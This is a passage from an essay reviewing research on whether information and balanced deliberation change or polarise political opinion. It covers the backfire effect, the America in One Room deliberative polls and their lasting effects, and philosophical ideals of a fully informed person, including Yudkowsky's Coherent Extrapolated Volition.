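A related fear is that correcting a false belief will strengthen it, which researchers call the *backfire effect*. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) gave people mock news articles containing a misleading claim, and some of the articles also included a correction. In one experiment, conservatives who read the correction that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion became more likely to believe that it did. In a second experiment on the same subject, the effect appeared only among conservatives who considered Iraq the country's most important issue.

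Other researchers have struggled to replicate the effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested 52 issues on more than 10,000 people and did not find it, according to Velez and Liu's *Confronting Core Issues* (2025). In two studies, Nyhan and Reifler also found that correcting a myth about vaccines made wary people less willing to get vaccinated, but a direct replication of the second study did not find this.

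In *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions*, Nyhan himself now argues that false beliefs last less because corrections backfire than because politicians and media keep repeating false claims and tying them to people's group identities.

Participants in these tests may not have cared enough about the issues for their views to harden, so Velez and Liu asked each participant which issues mattered most to them and had a language model, GPT-3, write arguments about those issues. In five experiments, calm arguments did not make people's views stronger, and some made them more moderate or less certain. Views hardened only when the arguments harshly attacked the participant's position. Kim, in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, likewise found that unwelcome evidence persuades partisans when nothing has stirred up their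 feelings. An insulting tone therefore seems more likely to cause backfire than the information itself.

### Why knowledgeable partisans disagree more

In 2012 Dan Kahan and colleagues reported that Americans who scored highest in science literacy and numeracy were the most divided over the risks of climate change. The division followed cultural outlook, such as how much people value equality or individual freedom. Kahan argues that believing what one's group believes can be reasonable. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but disagreeing with all her friends could do her a lot of harm. If she is good with numbers, she may be better at finding reasons for her group's position.

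A correlation between knowledge and disagreement does not show that learning causes the disagreement. Strong party loyalty may cause both, as Hannon suggests. Two well-informed people may also have learned different facts from different sources.

Stagnaro and Amsalem, in *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization*, tested the causal claim by teaching people about gun control. They gave participants an incentive to learn a variety of facts, according to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2025). Aharon (2025), in *Bridging Political Debates*, reports that the facts were balanced and that participants shifted towards more moderate policies. Kahan may well be right about who disagrees most, but this experiment contradicts the inference that teaching both sides more would push them further apart. However, it covers only one issue, and Guess and Coppock's participants hardly changed their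 views on gun control after seeing a single set of results.

### Discussion among like-minded people

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *law of group polarisation* is about the effect of discussion rather than facts. After members of a group discuss an issue, they tend to hold a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards.

Sunstein tested this in Colorado in 2005 with David Schkade and Reid Hastie. They put about 60 people into ten small groups, half of them in liberal Boulder and half in conservative Colorado Springs. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and tried to agree on an answer. Discussion made the Boulder groups more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, so the groups from the two cities ended further apart. Views within each group also became more alike.

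Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the two causes that Sunstein proposes for groups becoming more extreme. In a group that leans left, most of the arguments people hear will favour the left. People also compare themselves with their friends and allies, and shift their views to fit in. A third possible cause, from Brauer (1995), is that people who repeatedly state an opinion come to think mainly about whatever supports it. This could make them more extreme even if nobody gives them a new argument.

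The effect on like-minded people is familiar enough to appear in Myers and Twenge's textbook *Social Psychology*. Mixed groups in Deliberative Polls, which hear both sides, do not usually become more extreme, so the effect does not extend to discussion in general. The Colorado experiment is therefore better evidence about hearing more from one's own side than about becoming better informed.

### Moving in parallel

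Coppock (2022) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that people on opposite sides respond to the same information in roughly the same way. An article or advertisement typically moves each side by about 5 percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, in the direction of its argument. If 70 per cent of one party and 30 per cent of the other support a policy, a message in its favour might raise those figures to 75 and 35, leaving the parties still 40 points apart.

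In one experiment, Coppock and two colleagues showed some participants a newspaper article in which Rand Paul, a Republican senator, argued for a flat tax. On a seven-point scale, the article raised support for the tax by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. In a separate sample of journalists, lawyers and others connected to policymaking, the increases were 0.52 and 0.29. Because Republicans moved further than Democrats in the same direction, the article didn't bring the two parties' views closer together.

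Coppock considers such differences in size less important than the shared direction. The differences can also narrow the gap between the two sides. In the minimum wage experiment, two videos in favour of an increase raised support by 0.77 points among opponents but only 0.35 among supporters, many of whom were already near the top of the scale.

Opinion can also move in parallel over many years. Coppock shows that support for same-sex marriage rose among all 19 social groups that one series of American polls tracked from 2001 to 2017. It rose by 30 points among Democrats and 19 among Republicans, so the gap grew by 11 points although both parties moved the same way. Abortion is an exception, because Democrats and Republicans had almost identical views in the 1970s and 1980s but have since moved in opposite directions, perhaps partly because people changed parties to match their views.

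Information about who supports a policy can push people apart more directly. Learning that Republicans in Congress support a bill usually raises support among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats. Coppock calls such messages *group cues* and excludes them from his claim. Arguments can still persuade people who receive these cues. Velez and Liu cite an experiment in which persuasive messages worked nearly as well when people learned that their own party's leader disagreed.

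Two perfectly reasonable people can remain far apart after reading the same study. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, multiplies a person's odds that a claim is true by how much likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose one person thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a policy works, another thinks 70 per cent, and both read a favourable study that is twice as likely to appear if the policy works as if it doesn't. The first person's odds double from 3:7 to 6:7, or 46 per cent, and the second's from 7:3 to 14:3, or 82 per cent. The gap between them shrinks only from 40 points to 36.

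After five independent studies of this kind, they would be at about 93 and 99 per cent. Enough evidence can therefore bring factual beliefs together even when one piece hardly does, but only if people agree about what the evidence means. Coppock gives the example of a conspiracy theorist who sees film of a rocket launch as further proof that NASA faked the moon landing. Agreement on the facts also wouldn't settle a dispute between people who care about different things.

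### America in One Room

Fishkin and colleagues tested whether balanced discussion could bring opposing parties closer in a Deliberative Poll called America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas for a long weekend, and 523 stayed to the end. A control group of 844 people who did not attend answered the same main questions over about the same period.

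The Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room* reports on an experiment in which participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, and questioned experts on different sides. They rated 47 proposals before and after on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Their average score on seven factual questions rose from 46 to 60 per cent, while the control group's rose by 1 point.

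Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On each of these, at least 15 per cent of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15 per cent of Republicans had chosen the other. Most people in each party who had an opinion also leaned towards the end that their party's most extreme members had chosen. The table gives party averages for the five polarised proposals on immigration and then the seven on taxes, pay and redistribution.

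| Proposal | Democrats, before to after | Republicans, before to after | Gap, before to after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 to 2.39 | 7.05 to 4.72 | 3.75 to 2.33 |
| Give aid to reduce poverty and violence in Central America | 7.45 to 7.19 | 3.77 to 4.73 | 3.68 to 2.46 |
| Give more visas to low-skilled workers | 7.28 to 8.17 | 4.52 to 6.38 | 2.76 to 1.79 |
| Keep protecting immigrants whose parents brought them illegally as children | 8.74 to 9.25 | 4.64 to 6.11 | 4.10 to 3.14 |
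| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to stay | 3.26 to 2.44 | 7.93 to 5.32 | 4.67 to 2.88 |
| Tax capital gains like wages | 6.35 to 6.49 | 4.61 to 4.58 | 1.74 to 1.91 |
| Tax the wealth of the richest | 8.16 to 7.33 | 3.83 to 3.91 | 4.33 to 3.42 |
| Repeal the estate tax | 3.33 to 3.27 | 5.66 to 5.42 | 2.33 to 2.15 |
| Cut the corporate tax rate | 2.50 to 1.57 | 5.77 to 3.45 | 3.27 to 1.88 |
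| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 to 6.34 | 3.26 to 2.57 | 5.05 to 3.77 |
| Pay public college tuition for students who cannot afford it | 7.58 to 6.47 | 2.59 to 2.65 | 4.99 to 3.82 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.82 to 3.51 | 2.68 to 1.35 | 4.14 to 2.16 |

Republicans moved most on immigration. The share who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home before applying fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Many participants had relatives or acquaintances without papers, and their experiences came up in the discussion, so stories as well as facts may have changed people's minds. Democrats moved most on several expensive or ambitious economic proposals. Their support for the savings bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. Some worried about the national debt or about imposing one minimum wage on very different places.

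Published counts of how often the parties drew closer differ. De Witte (2021) reports in a Stanford news article, *Could deliberative democracy depolarize America?*, that they did so on 22 of the 26 proposals, with significant movement on 19. Fishkin and colleagues give the same figures, but their own averages show a smaller gap on 23. The three exceptions are the proposals on the capital gains tax, oil and gas production, and the Green New Deal, a plan for public investment in infrastructure and renewable energy.

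The gap shrank by a statistically significant amount on 18 proposals. Fishkin and colleagues count 19 by adding the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. The gap on that proposal did not shrink significantly, but Republicans moved from opposition to support, joining the Democrats. A third figure, 20 of 26, also includes the trade agreement but comes from a different test, which compares the change in the gap among participants with the change in the control group. The two tests can therefore give different results for the same proposal.

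The parties moved closer together but remained far from agreement. Across all 26 proposals, the average gap between them fell from about 3.9 to 3.0 points, so roughly three-quarters of it remained. On most proposals both parties moved in the same direction, as Coppock would expect, and the gap shrank because one moved further than the other. On refugees, for example, Democrats moved further from the middle of the scale, but Republicans moved more than twice as far in the same direction.

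Fishkin and colleagues think partisans moved closer together because they had previously heard mostly one side. Suppose there are ten good arguments for a policy and ten against, and each moves anyone who hears it by 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Two women start at 50. One has heard eight arguments for the policy and two against, so she is at 68. The other has heard two for and eight against, so she is at 32. If both hear the same new argument, they move 3 points in the same direction and stay 36 apart. But if each hears all 20 arguments, both end at 50. On this account, information removes the part of a gap that comes from having heard different things, but not the part that comes from different values.

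The organisers also removed many of the group cues that an election campaign on the same issues would be full of. Larry Diamond, one of the researchers, told de Witte that they avoided the words "Democrat", "Republican", "Trump" and "Obama" in the briefing materials and, as far as possible, in the discussions.

The people who started at 0 or 10 drew closer on all 26 proposals. Some of this was inevitable, because a person at 10 can only stay there or move down. But the participants converged significantly more than the control group, which faced the same limit. Democrats also felt 13 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and Republicans 14 points warmer, though some of the event's effects later faded.

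By contrast, the parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less polarised proposals. America in One Room is therefore good evidence that balanced discussion can narrow the widest party divisions, but weaker evidence that such discussion brings people together in general.

### Agreeing on what the question is

People may continue to prefer different policies but come to agree about how the options relate to one another. This can matter a great deal when there are more than two options. Suppose a town must choose between coal, gas and wind power, and its people fall into three equal groups:

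- The first group prefers coal, then gas, then wind.
- The second prefers gas, then wind, then coal.
- The third prefers wind, then coal, then gas.

Two-thirds of the town prefer coal to gas, two-thirds prefer gas to wind, and two-thirds prefer wind to coal. Every option loses to another, so the town has no definite majority opinion, however well informed its people are.

Now suppose everyone comes to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness, with coal at one end, gas in the middle and wind at the other. People in the third group still want wind most, but they now rank gas above coal because it is cleaner. Gas then beats both coal and wind by two to one, although only a third of the town likes it best. Rankings are *single-peaked* when the options fit on one line and each person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. With an odd number of voters and no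 ties, the middle voter's favourite then beats every alternative.

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, looked for this change on 13 issues from nine Deliberative Polls. For each issue, they measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along the same order of options. On average, this share rose by 10 percentage points. It rose by nearly 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and by about 5 among those who knew less, so learning may have contributed.

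Participants did not generally come to agree on the best option. The chance that two randomly chosen people had the same first choice rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell by almost 5 percentage points on average. List and colleagues distinguish this kind of agreement from *meta-agreement*, in which people agree on what they are disagreeing about.

The share of participants with single-peaked rankings rose on issues that had received less public attention, such as how Texas should meet its electricity needs. It did not rise on average on the three most prominent issues (the British monarchy, Australia's choice of head of state and the New Haven airport). On these issues, it rose among participants who knew more at the end but fell among those who knew less.

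## Do the changes last?

Researchers usually measure opinion as soon as a discussion or experiment ends, while the arguments are still fresh. Months later, many people have drifted back towards their old views. It is then unclear whether their informed opinion is closer to the answer they gave just after learning about the issue or to the later one.

### America in One Room, ten months later

America in One Room, the 2019 Deliberative Poll in Dallas that brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, had an unusually thorough follow-up. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed the participants and the control group again in July 2020, October 2020 and just after that year's presidential election (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024).

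Each participant's policy score is the average of their ratings of the 26 extremely polarised proposals. The researchers reversed some ratings so that 0 is always the most liberal answer and 10 the most conservative. For example, a rating of 8 for a $15 minimum wage becomes a 2. The table shows the participants' average scores.

| Issue area | Before the event | End of the event | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
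| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Participants moved left in four areas and right on the economy. These shifts partly cancelled out, so the overall score fell by only 0.27. The immigration score fell by more than four times as much.

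By July 2020, about 70 per cent of the shift on immigration had disappeared, as had about 85 per cent of the shifts on foreign policy and the economy. Only the small shift on health care remained almost intact, and by then the country was several months into a pandemic. The overall score was still 0.09 lower than before the event, but Fishkin and colleagues found no clear lasting effect when they compared this change with the control group's.

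Feelings about the other party changed in a similar way. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) reports that Republicans with the strongest policy views had warmed towards Democrats, from 5 to 29 on a 100-point scale, and their Democratic counterparts had warmed towards Republicans, from 8 to 24. A year later, most of these gains had disappeared.

### A large difference in votes

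In October 2020 the researchers asked people how they intended to vote, but did not repeat the policy questions. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants (59.5 to 31.3 per cent) and by 3.8 points in the control group (44.6 to 40.8 per cent). The difference of 24.4 points is equivalent to about 12 people in 100 switching from Trump to Biden, because each switch adds two points to the lead.

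This is surprising because political scientists generally find votes harder to change than policy opinions. Fishkin and colleagues think the event made people more politically engaged, which they call a "civic awakening". Ten months later, participants were more likely than the controls to think their political opinions were worth listening to, and they followed the campaign more closely. They were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. That knowledge had not improved by the end of the event, so participants must have picked it up afterwards.

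Engagement alone does not explain why they preferred Biden. The effect was strongest among people with policy scores between 3 and 5, who leaned slightly left but had often paid little attention to politics. The researchers argue that once these people took more interest, they voted for the candidate closer to their views. Ms. Magazine's *A Year-Long Experiment Attempted to See if Americans Can Agree on Politics* (2020) also reports that Biden's edge came from independents and people who only leaned towards a party. In an election where the middle leaned right, the same mechanism would help a Republican.

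Fishkin and colleagues tested this explanation with *causal mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. In the simplest version, researchers estimate how much the event raised attention to the campaign, then how much attention raises the chance of voting among otherwise similar people, and multiply the two. Increased attention to the campaign raised the chance that a participant intended to vote by about 2.5 percentage points, greater confidence in their own opinions raised it by 1.2 points, and greater political knowledge raised it by 0.9.

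None of these three steps clearly raised support for Biden before the election. The only step that did was movement to the left during the weekend, which raised it by about 1.8 points in the whole sample and 5 or 6 points in the middle group. Biden's support was 14.9 points higher among participants than among the controls, so this step accounts for about an eighth of the difference. It is also odd that a shift in policy views would affect votes in October when most of that shift had disappeared by July. The theory of a civic awakening therefore explains turnout better than the preference for Biden.

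### Were the two groups alike to begin with?

The participants may have favoured Biden partly because they were more liberal from the start. Before the event, their average policy score was already 0.33 lower than the control group's, which is more than the 0.27 the event moved them. The share with no education beyond high school was 11 points lower among participants than in the control group, the share of Republicans was 5 points lower and the share of Democrats was 3 points higher. If all partisans voted for their own party, the difference in party membership alone would add 8 points to Biden's lead, a third of the 24.4 points that need explaining.

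*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* shows that these differences stayed about the same from one survey to the next, so people dropping out did not cause the gap in voting. But this doesn't account for differences that existed from the beginning. In a more useful check, the researchers used the control group to build an equation that predicts a person's vote from her 2019 answers, including her party, policy score and opinions of Trump and Biden, and then applied it to the participants. Those in the middle group, especially people without a college degree, chose Biden more often than the equation predicted, while predictions for the rest were close to correct.

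Measured differences therefore do not explain the whole gap, but unmeasured ones, such as how open people were to changing their vote, might explain more of it.

Directly comparing the event's participants with the control group can be misleading. Ms. Magazine reports that participants were more disappointed than the control group in the government's response to Covid-19, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared people who had similar policy scores in 2019. The event probably won Biden some votes, but far fewer than one would infer from the raw figures.

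A later poll avoids part of this problem. A year after the 2021 online event on climate and energy, *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* compared people's views on which party should control Congress. Among those who called climate the most important issue, participants were 10 per cent more likely than the controls to want Democratic control. Among those who thought climate unimportant, participants were 23 per cent less likely than the controls to want Democratic control. A group that was simply more liberal would not differ from the controls in both directions. The event also did not change how strongly people's views on crime, which they had not discussed, were related to their preferred party. Deliberation seems to have led people to connect their vote with their views on climate.

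### Three months later

The changes lasted better in an online Deliberative Poll of more than 500 people on how America runs its elections. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and its partners ran the event and surveyed the participants again about three months later. The table shows the percentage of all participants who agreed.

| Position | Before | After | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
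| Restore voting rights to people with felony convictions when they leave prison | 50 | 65 | 58 |
| Oppose letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility | 49 | 72 | 59 |
| Check a random sample of ballots after each election | 57 | 64 | 64 |
| Make each state's chief electoral officer non-partisan | 49 | 54 | 54 |
| Make sure everyone who wants to vote can do so | 75 | 92 | 85 |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44 | 53 | 49 |
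| Keep the current system of single-member districts | 46 | 40 | 39 |

On average, about three-fifths of the change remained. Among Republicans, support for letting citizens register to vote online rose from 30 per cent before the event to 48 per cent at the end, then fell to 38 per cent three months later, keeping a little less than half of the gain. The share of all participants who thought their political opinions were worth listening to rose from 65 to 75 per cent and was still 74 per cent at the follow-up, so confidence again lasted better than most of the policy changes.

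These figures make the changes look more lasting than they were, because the follow-up report covers only policy changes that were still significant, relative to the control group, after three months. The average leaves out changes that vanished, whereas the policy score for America in One Room includes all 26 polarised proposals. The follow-up also came after three months rather than ten, so the two polls do not show that opinions about elections last especially long.

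At Europolis, participants' support for combating climate change rose, and nearly three-fifths of that rise remained in August, though the control group's support had risen too.

More than 400 first-time voters took part in America in One Room: The Youth Vote in July 2024, and organisers followed up with them once before that year's election and once after. Siu reports "some persistent opinion changes" in *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, including more commitment to bipartisan solutions on energy, and says that many participants felt more confident discussing policy.

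### After an article or a conversation with an AI system

A brief article or conversation can also have effects that last for weeks. In Coppock's experiment with newspaper opinion articles, which included Rand Paul's case for a flat tax, roughly half of the immediate effect remained after ten days, and that half shrank little over the next few weeks. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues questioned people a month after a political conversation with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained. In the later experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders, most of the effect had faded within months.

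Fading means something different here because the articles and AI systems argued for only one side. Someone who moves 10 points towards a policy after hearing only the case for it, then moves back 6 points as she hears the case against it, may be getting closer to her informed opinion. If she had moved the 10 points after a balanced event, moving back 6 could take her further from that opinion.

### Why do opinions go back?

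People's views may change back because they forget what they learned. Fishkin and colleagues expect memories to fade but argue that this does not undermine a Deliberative Poll, which aims to find out what people think when an issue is fresh and they have engaged with the competing arguments. If forgetting is the cause, the opinion at the end of the event is the better guide, because people had more information when they formed it. Forgetting might also explain why support for the death penalty rebounded years after Bohm's courses.

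New messages may also push people back toward their earlier views. The Dallas participants went home to a bitter presidential campaign. If the messages they heard were mostly one-sided, their opinion at the end of the event is still the better guide, but if those messages included important new facts, their later opinion may be better informed. New facts are unlikely to explain most of the reversal in Dallas, because they would have reached the control group too, and its policy views hardly changed. One-sided campaigning could have kept the control group's views steady while pulling the participants back toward their earlier ones.

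Friends and family may have a similar influence. A Republican who became more favourable to refugees while in Dallas may have gone home to people who didn't share her new view. If she then changed her answer to fit in, her earlier opinion is better evidence of what she would think if informed, but if her friends raised good objections that the experts had missed, her later opinion is better evidence.

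The least favourable possibility for Deliberative Polls is that the persuasion was superficial. Participants may have been swayed by the friendly atmosphere, or accepted arguments that seemed weaker once they had time to think. In that case, their later opinions would be the better guide, and measuring opinion at the end of the event would overstate the effect of information.

The existing evidence does not settle why the changes fade. In the poll on elections, the share of Republicans who thought that easier registration would lead to more fraud fell from 57 to 41 per cent and then rose to 49, so half of the change disappeared. About half of the change in their support for online registration disappeared too. This suggests that the change in support partly reversed because the change in belief did, as would happen if people forgot the evidence or heard new claims about fraud. But people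 who had never really accepted the evidence might give the same answers.

Participants' votes in 2020 are weak evidence to the contrary. Their policy scores at the end of the Dallas event predicted their votes slightly less well than their scores from before it, and their scores from July 2020 predicted them best. If the event had revealed what people really cared about, one might expect the scores from the end of it to predict votes better than the earlier ones. However, the parties campaign on familiar positions, so an opinion that departs from those positions will predict votes poorly even if it is well considered.

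Better-timed surveys could help separate these explanations. If participants were mainly being polite, their answers should change within days of their return home, while they still remember most of what they learned. If they are forgetting, their answers should change more gradually. If campaign messages are responsible, opinions should change most on the issues that candidates talk about. To test the influence of friends and family, organisers could let a randomly chosen half of the participants bring someone close to them, and see whether those participants keep their new opinions longer.

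The most direct test would be to send the original briefing, with the arguments on both sides, to a random half of the participants several months after an event, then give everyone the factual quiz and the policy questions again. If the reminded half returned to the opinions they held at the end of the event, forgetting or one-sided messages would be the likely cause of the reversal. If they relearned the facts but kept their later opinions, superficial persuasion would be the more likely explanation.

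Without such tests, it is reasonable to treat the two measurements as a range. Support for restoring voting rights to people leaving prison rose by 15 points and was still 8 points higher after three months. If politeness inflated the first figure and forgetting reduced the second, the effect of the information lies between them.

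## How far can these findings be extended to a fully informed person?

People in these studies learned for a few minutes, a weekend or, at most, a semester. Some philosophers and some people who think about advanced AI want to know what people would choose if they knew vastly more.

### Two ideals

Railton's full-information account defines a person's good as what her fully informed self would want her to want. Under his definition, quoted in a LessWrong forum post co-written by the user crazy88, the informed self must be fully and vividly informed about herself and her circumstances, make no mistakes in her thinking and always choose suitable means to her ends. Vividness matters because someone can know that lighthouse keepers are lonely without knowing what the loneliness is like.

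Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had the more practical aim of deciding what goal programmers should give a superintelligent AI. He thought any short list of moral principles would leave out most of what people care about, so he proposed that the AI first work out what humanity would want if people were better informed and wiser. That answer would determine what the AI did next, including whether it should replace itself with something else.

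He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Handing over box A would follow Fred's request but would not help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky calls what a person would want after corrections like this their *volition*. To extrapolate it, he imagines four changes:

- People know more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is.
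- They think faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better.
- They become more like the people they wish they were. If Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred but wishes he were free of hatred, his volition does not include the murder.
- They have "grown up farther together", so the extrapolation includes what they would learn from one another.

The AI would act only where many people's volitions agree, or *cohere*. In Yudkowsky's sketch, the strength of a preference matters as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of humanity might block a weak, confused one among 60 per cent. He considered the details provisional and wrote that he might scrap the whole idea within a year.

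### How far the studies fall short

In the simulations of American policy opinion, the top of the knowledge scale was 23 points on a quiz. The Manchester quiz had only seven usable questions. Luskin and colleagues suggest that a person with a perfect score might know 10 per cent, or only 1 per cent, of everything there is to know about the subject. They call the weekend a "relatively mild intervention" that cannot make up for a lifetime of inattention.

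The studies also cover Yudkowsky's four changes unevenly. All of them provide evidence about what happens when people know more. Deliberative Polls add some time to think and to talk with strangers, though a weekend of discussion is far less than growing up together. None of the studies makes people more like the people they wish they were.

Mansbridge's definition of interests also requires lived experience of each option, which the studies do not provide. Althaus does not equate his simulated opinions with people's true interests. He observes that scholars since Marx have tried and failed to establish when people's opinions conflict with their interests, and a simulation based on quiz scores does not solve that problem.

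Yudkowsky uses *distance* as a rough measure of how far an extrapolation goes. At a short distance, a person would readily agree with her extrapolated volition if someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need a long education before it seemed obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. Most of the changes in these studies are at a short distance, or at the near end of a medium one, because ordinary people reached them within days. The studies are much weaker evidence about changes at longer distances.

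### An extrapolation from Manchester

The Manchester results allow a rough calculation of what would have happened if the participants had learned more. On the index of support for police powers and resources, the coefficient of knowledge was −0.100, which is the difference in movement between people with a perfect final score and people with a score of zero. The average final score was 0.617. If everybody had scored 1, the equation predicts this further change:

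−0.100 × (1 − 0.617) = −0.038

With perfect scores, the change would have been about three-fifths larger than the observed −0.062. The table shows the same calculation for all five indices.

| Index | Before the event | After the event | Predicted with perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter punishment | 0.597 | 0.537 | 0.508 |
| Police powers and resources | 0.648 | 0.586 | 0.548 |
| Relaxing defendants' protections | 0.445 | 0.406 | 0.377 |
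| Self-protection | 0.696 | 0.662 | 0.637 |
| Tackling social causes of crime | 0.787 | 0.835 | 0.832 |

No average crosses the midpoint of 0.5, although support for stricter punishment comes close. Even if sampling error were the only source of uncertainty, the further change in the police figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.011 to −0.065.

The calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that knowledge caused the differences between participants, which is doubtful, and that each extra correct answer has the same effect as the last. Also, a person who can answer seven questions is not fully informed.

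The straight line cannot continue far beyond a perfect quiz score, so the effect of new information must shrink at some point. If a perfect score represented a tenth of all the relevant knowledge, full information would be a score of 10. The equation would then predict that support for the police proposals would fall by a further 0.94 from 0.586, on a scale that stops at 0.

The estimate for a fully informed person depends heavily on how fast the effect of further knowledge shrinks. If further knowledge comes in blocks, each as large as the whole quiz, and each block has half the effect of the one before, then all the blocks beyond a perfect score lower average support by a total of 0.100, to about 0.45, on the other side of the midpoint. If the ratio is a tenth instead of half, they lower it by only 0.011, to about 0.54. The Manchester data cannot show which rate is closer to the truth.

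### Would opinion keep moving in the same direction?

Luskin and colleagues suggest that the changes in opinion at a Deliberative Poll may matter more than the final averages, because the changes indicate the direction in which actual opinion would move if people were ideally informed. But they accept that opinion could move back if people learned still more.

One reason opinion might turn back as people learn more is that facts can offset one another, as may have happened with the six facts about welfare. Suppose 100 unrelated facts bear on a policy, and each is equally likely to move opinion up or down by about one point. The net shift will typically be around 3 points after the first ten facts and around 10 points after all 100. The direction of the shift after ten facts will match the final direction only about six times in ten.

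Real facts are usually less independent than this. If prison does little to reform people, for example, many separate statistics will reflect it, and someone who has seen a few of them can roughly predict the rest. Early changes in that person's views are then a better guide to the final direction.

A single fact that nobody has yet discovered could also outweigh everything people know now. A survey of doctors in 1840 could not have shown what they would think about washing their hands once they knew about germs, because even the best-informed doctors did not know about them. Simulations have the same limit because they can only copy opinions that some respondents already hold, and a Deliberative Poll can draw only on what its experts know.

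Learning may also change people's values. The voter in the earlier example gave a fall in crime a weight of 10 and the cost of prisons a weight of −4. She thought more prisons had a 50 per cent chance of reducing crime, so her total was 1 and she was in favour. If visiting a prison makes her care more about the people inside, and the weight she gives the costs changes from −4 to −6, her total becomes −1 and she is against, even though she still thinks more prisons are just as likely to reduce crime.

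Such changes could be much larger over a lifetime of learning. The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical simulation will end. The hunter-gatherer could not form the scientist's wish without years of study. It is hard to say whether a wish he acquired that way would reflect what he had wanted all along or only the effect of the studying.

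### Who chooses the information, and in what order?

Nobody can take in everything at once, so somebody has to decide what people hear and when. That choice can matter a lot, as in the experiments where AI systems moved people towards whichever side the researchers had assigned them. Balanced events seem less sensitive to the choice of speakers, judging by the similar results of the eight regional polls on electricity. But Luskin and colleagues note that all eight polls covered the same issues and used nearly identical questionnaires. The polls therefore could not show whether a different approach to the subject would have led people to different views.

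*Framing* means presenting an issue in a way that brings some considerations to mind before others. The Manchester experts did this when they asked participants to imagine being wrongly accused. Luskin and colleagues think this framing may have contributed to the increase in support for suspects' rights, alongside any new information. Other speakers could have asked people to imagine being burgled and the court letting the burglar go. A fully informed person would have imagined both situations but would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

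The order of the arguments can matter even when everybody hears all of them. Suppose a woman's support for a policy starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and each argument moves her a tenth of the remaining distance towards 100 if it is for the policy, or towards 0 if it is against. If she hears ten arguments for the policy and then ten against, she ends at about 29. If she hears the ten against first, she ends at about 71. If the two sides take turns, she ends at about 48 or 52, depending on which side speaks last. Recent arguments count for more in this model because each one partly erases the effect of those before it. Early arguments can count for more if they make her sceptical of later ones.

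Sobel writes that a careful researcher who wanted to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best would clean the person's palate between flavours and vary the order, so that the lingering taste of toothpaste did not spoil the first one. Organisers could test political opinions similarly, by giving randomly chosen groups the same arguments in different orders. If the groups reached the same opinion, it would make sense to speak of *the* informed opinion. If they did not, there would be a range of informed opinions, and more information of the same kind would not necessarily narrow it.

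The New Haven experiment came close to such a test. Participants who discussed revenue sharing first ended with almost the same average opinion on it as those who discussed it second. But the researchers varied the order of the topics, not the order of the arguments about each one.

Yudkowsky expects people's final views to depend partly on the path they take to reach them. He imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want an AI's program to say. Fred would need years of education to answer, and versions of him with slightly different histories would write different programs. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability *spread*, and wants the AI to leave options open where spread is large. He also allows that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different final definitions, or to much the same one.

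### Can one person be fully informed?

Some philosophers doubt that the ideal of a fully informed person makes sense. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable, although he later defended the use of informed desires against the charge that it has no justification. crazy88 and a co-author summarise his objections, including that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. For example, a nun who had first spent thirty years as a gambler would not experience the convent as other nuns do.

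The informed self might therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may not be a reliable way to judge it, and the process might drive the person mad. Even if she stayed sane, her judgement might change over time, and it is unclear which of her successive selves should give the advice. She might also consider her ordinary self so inferior that she thought that self better off dead.

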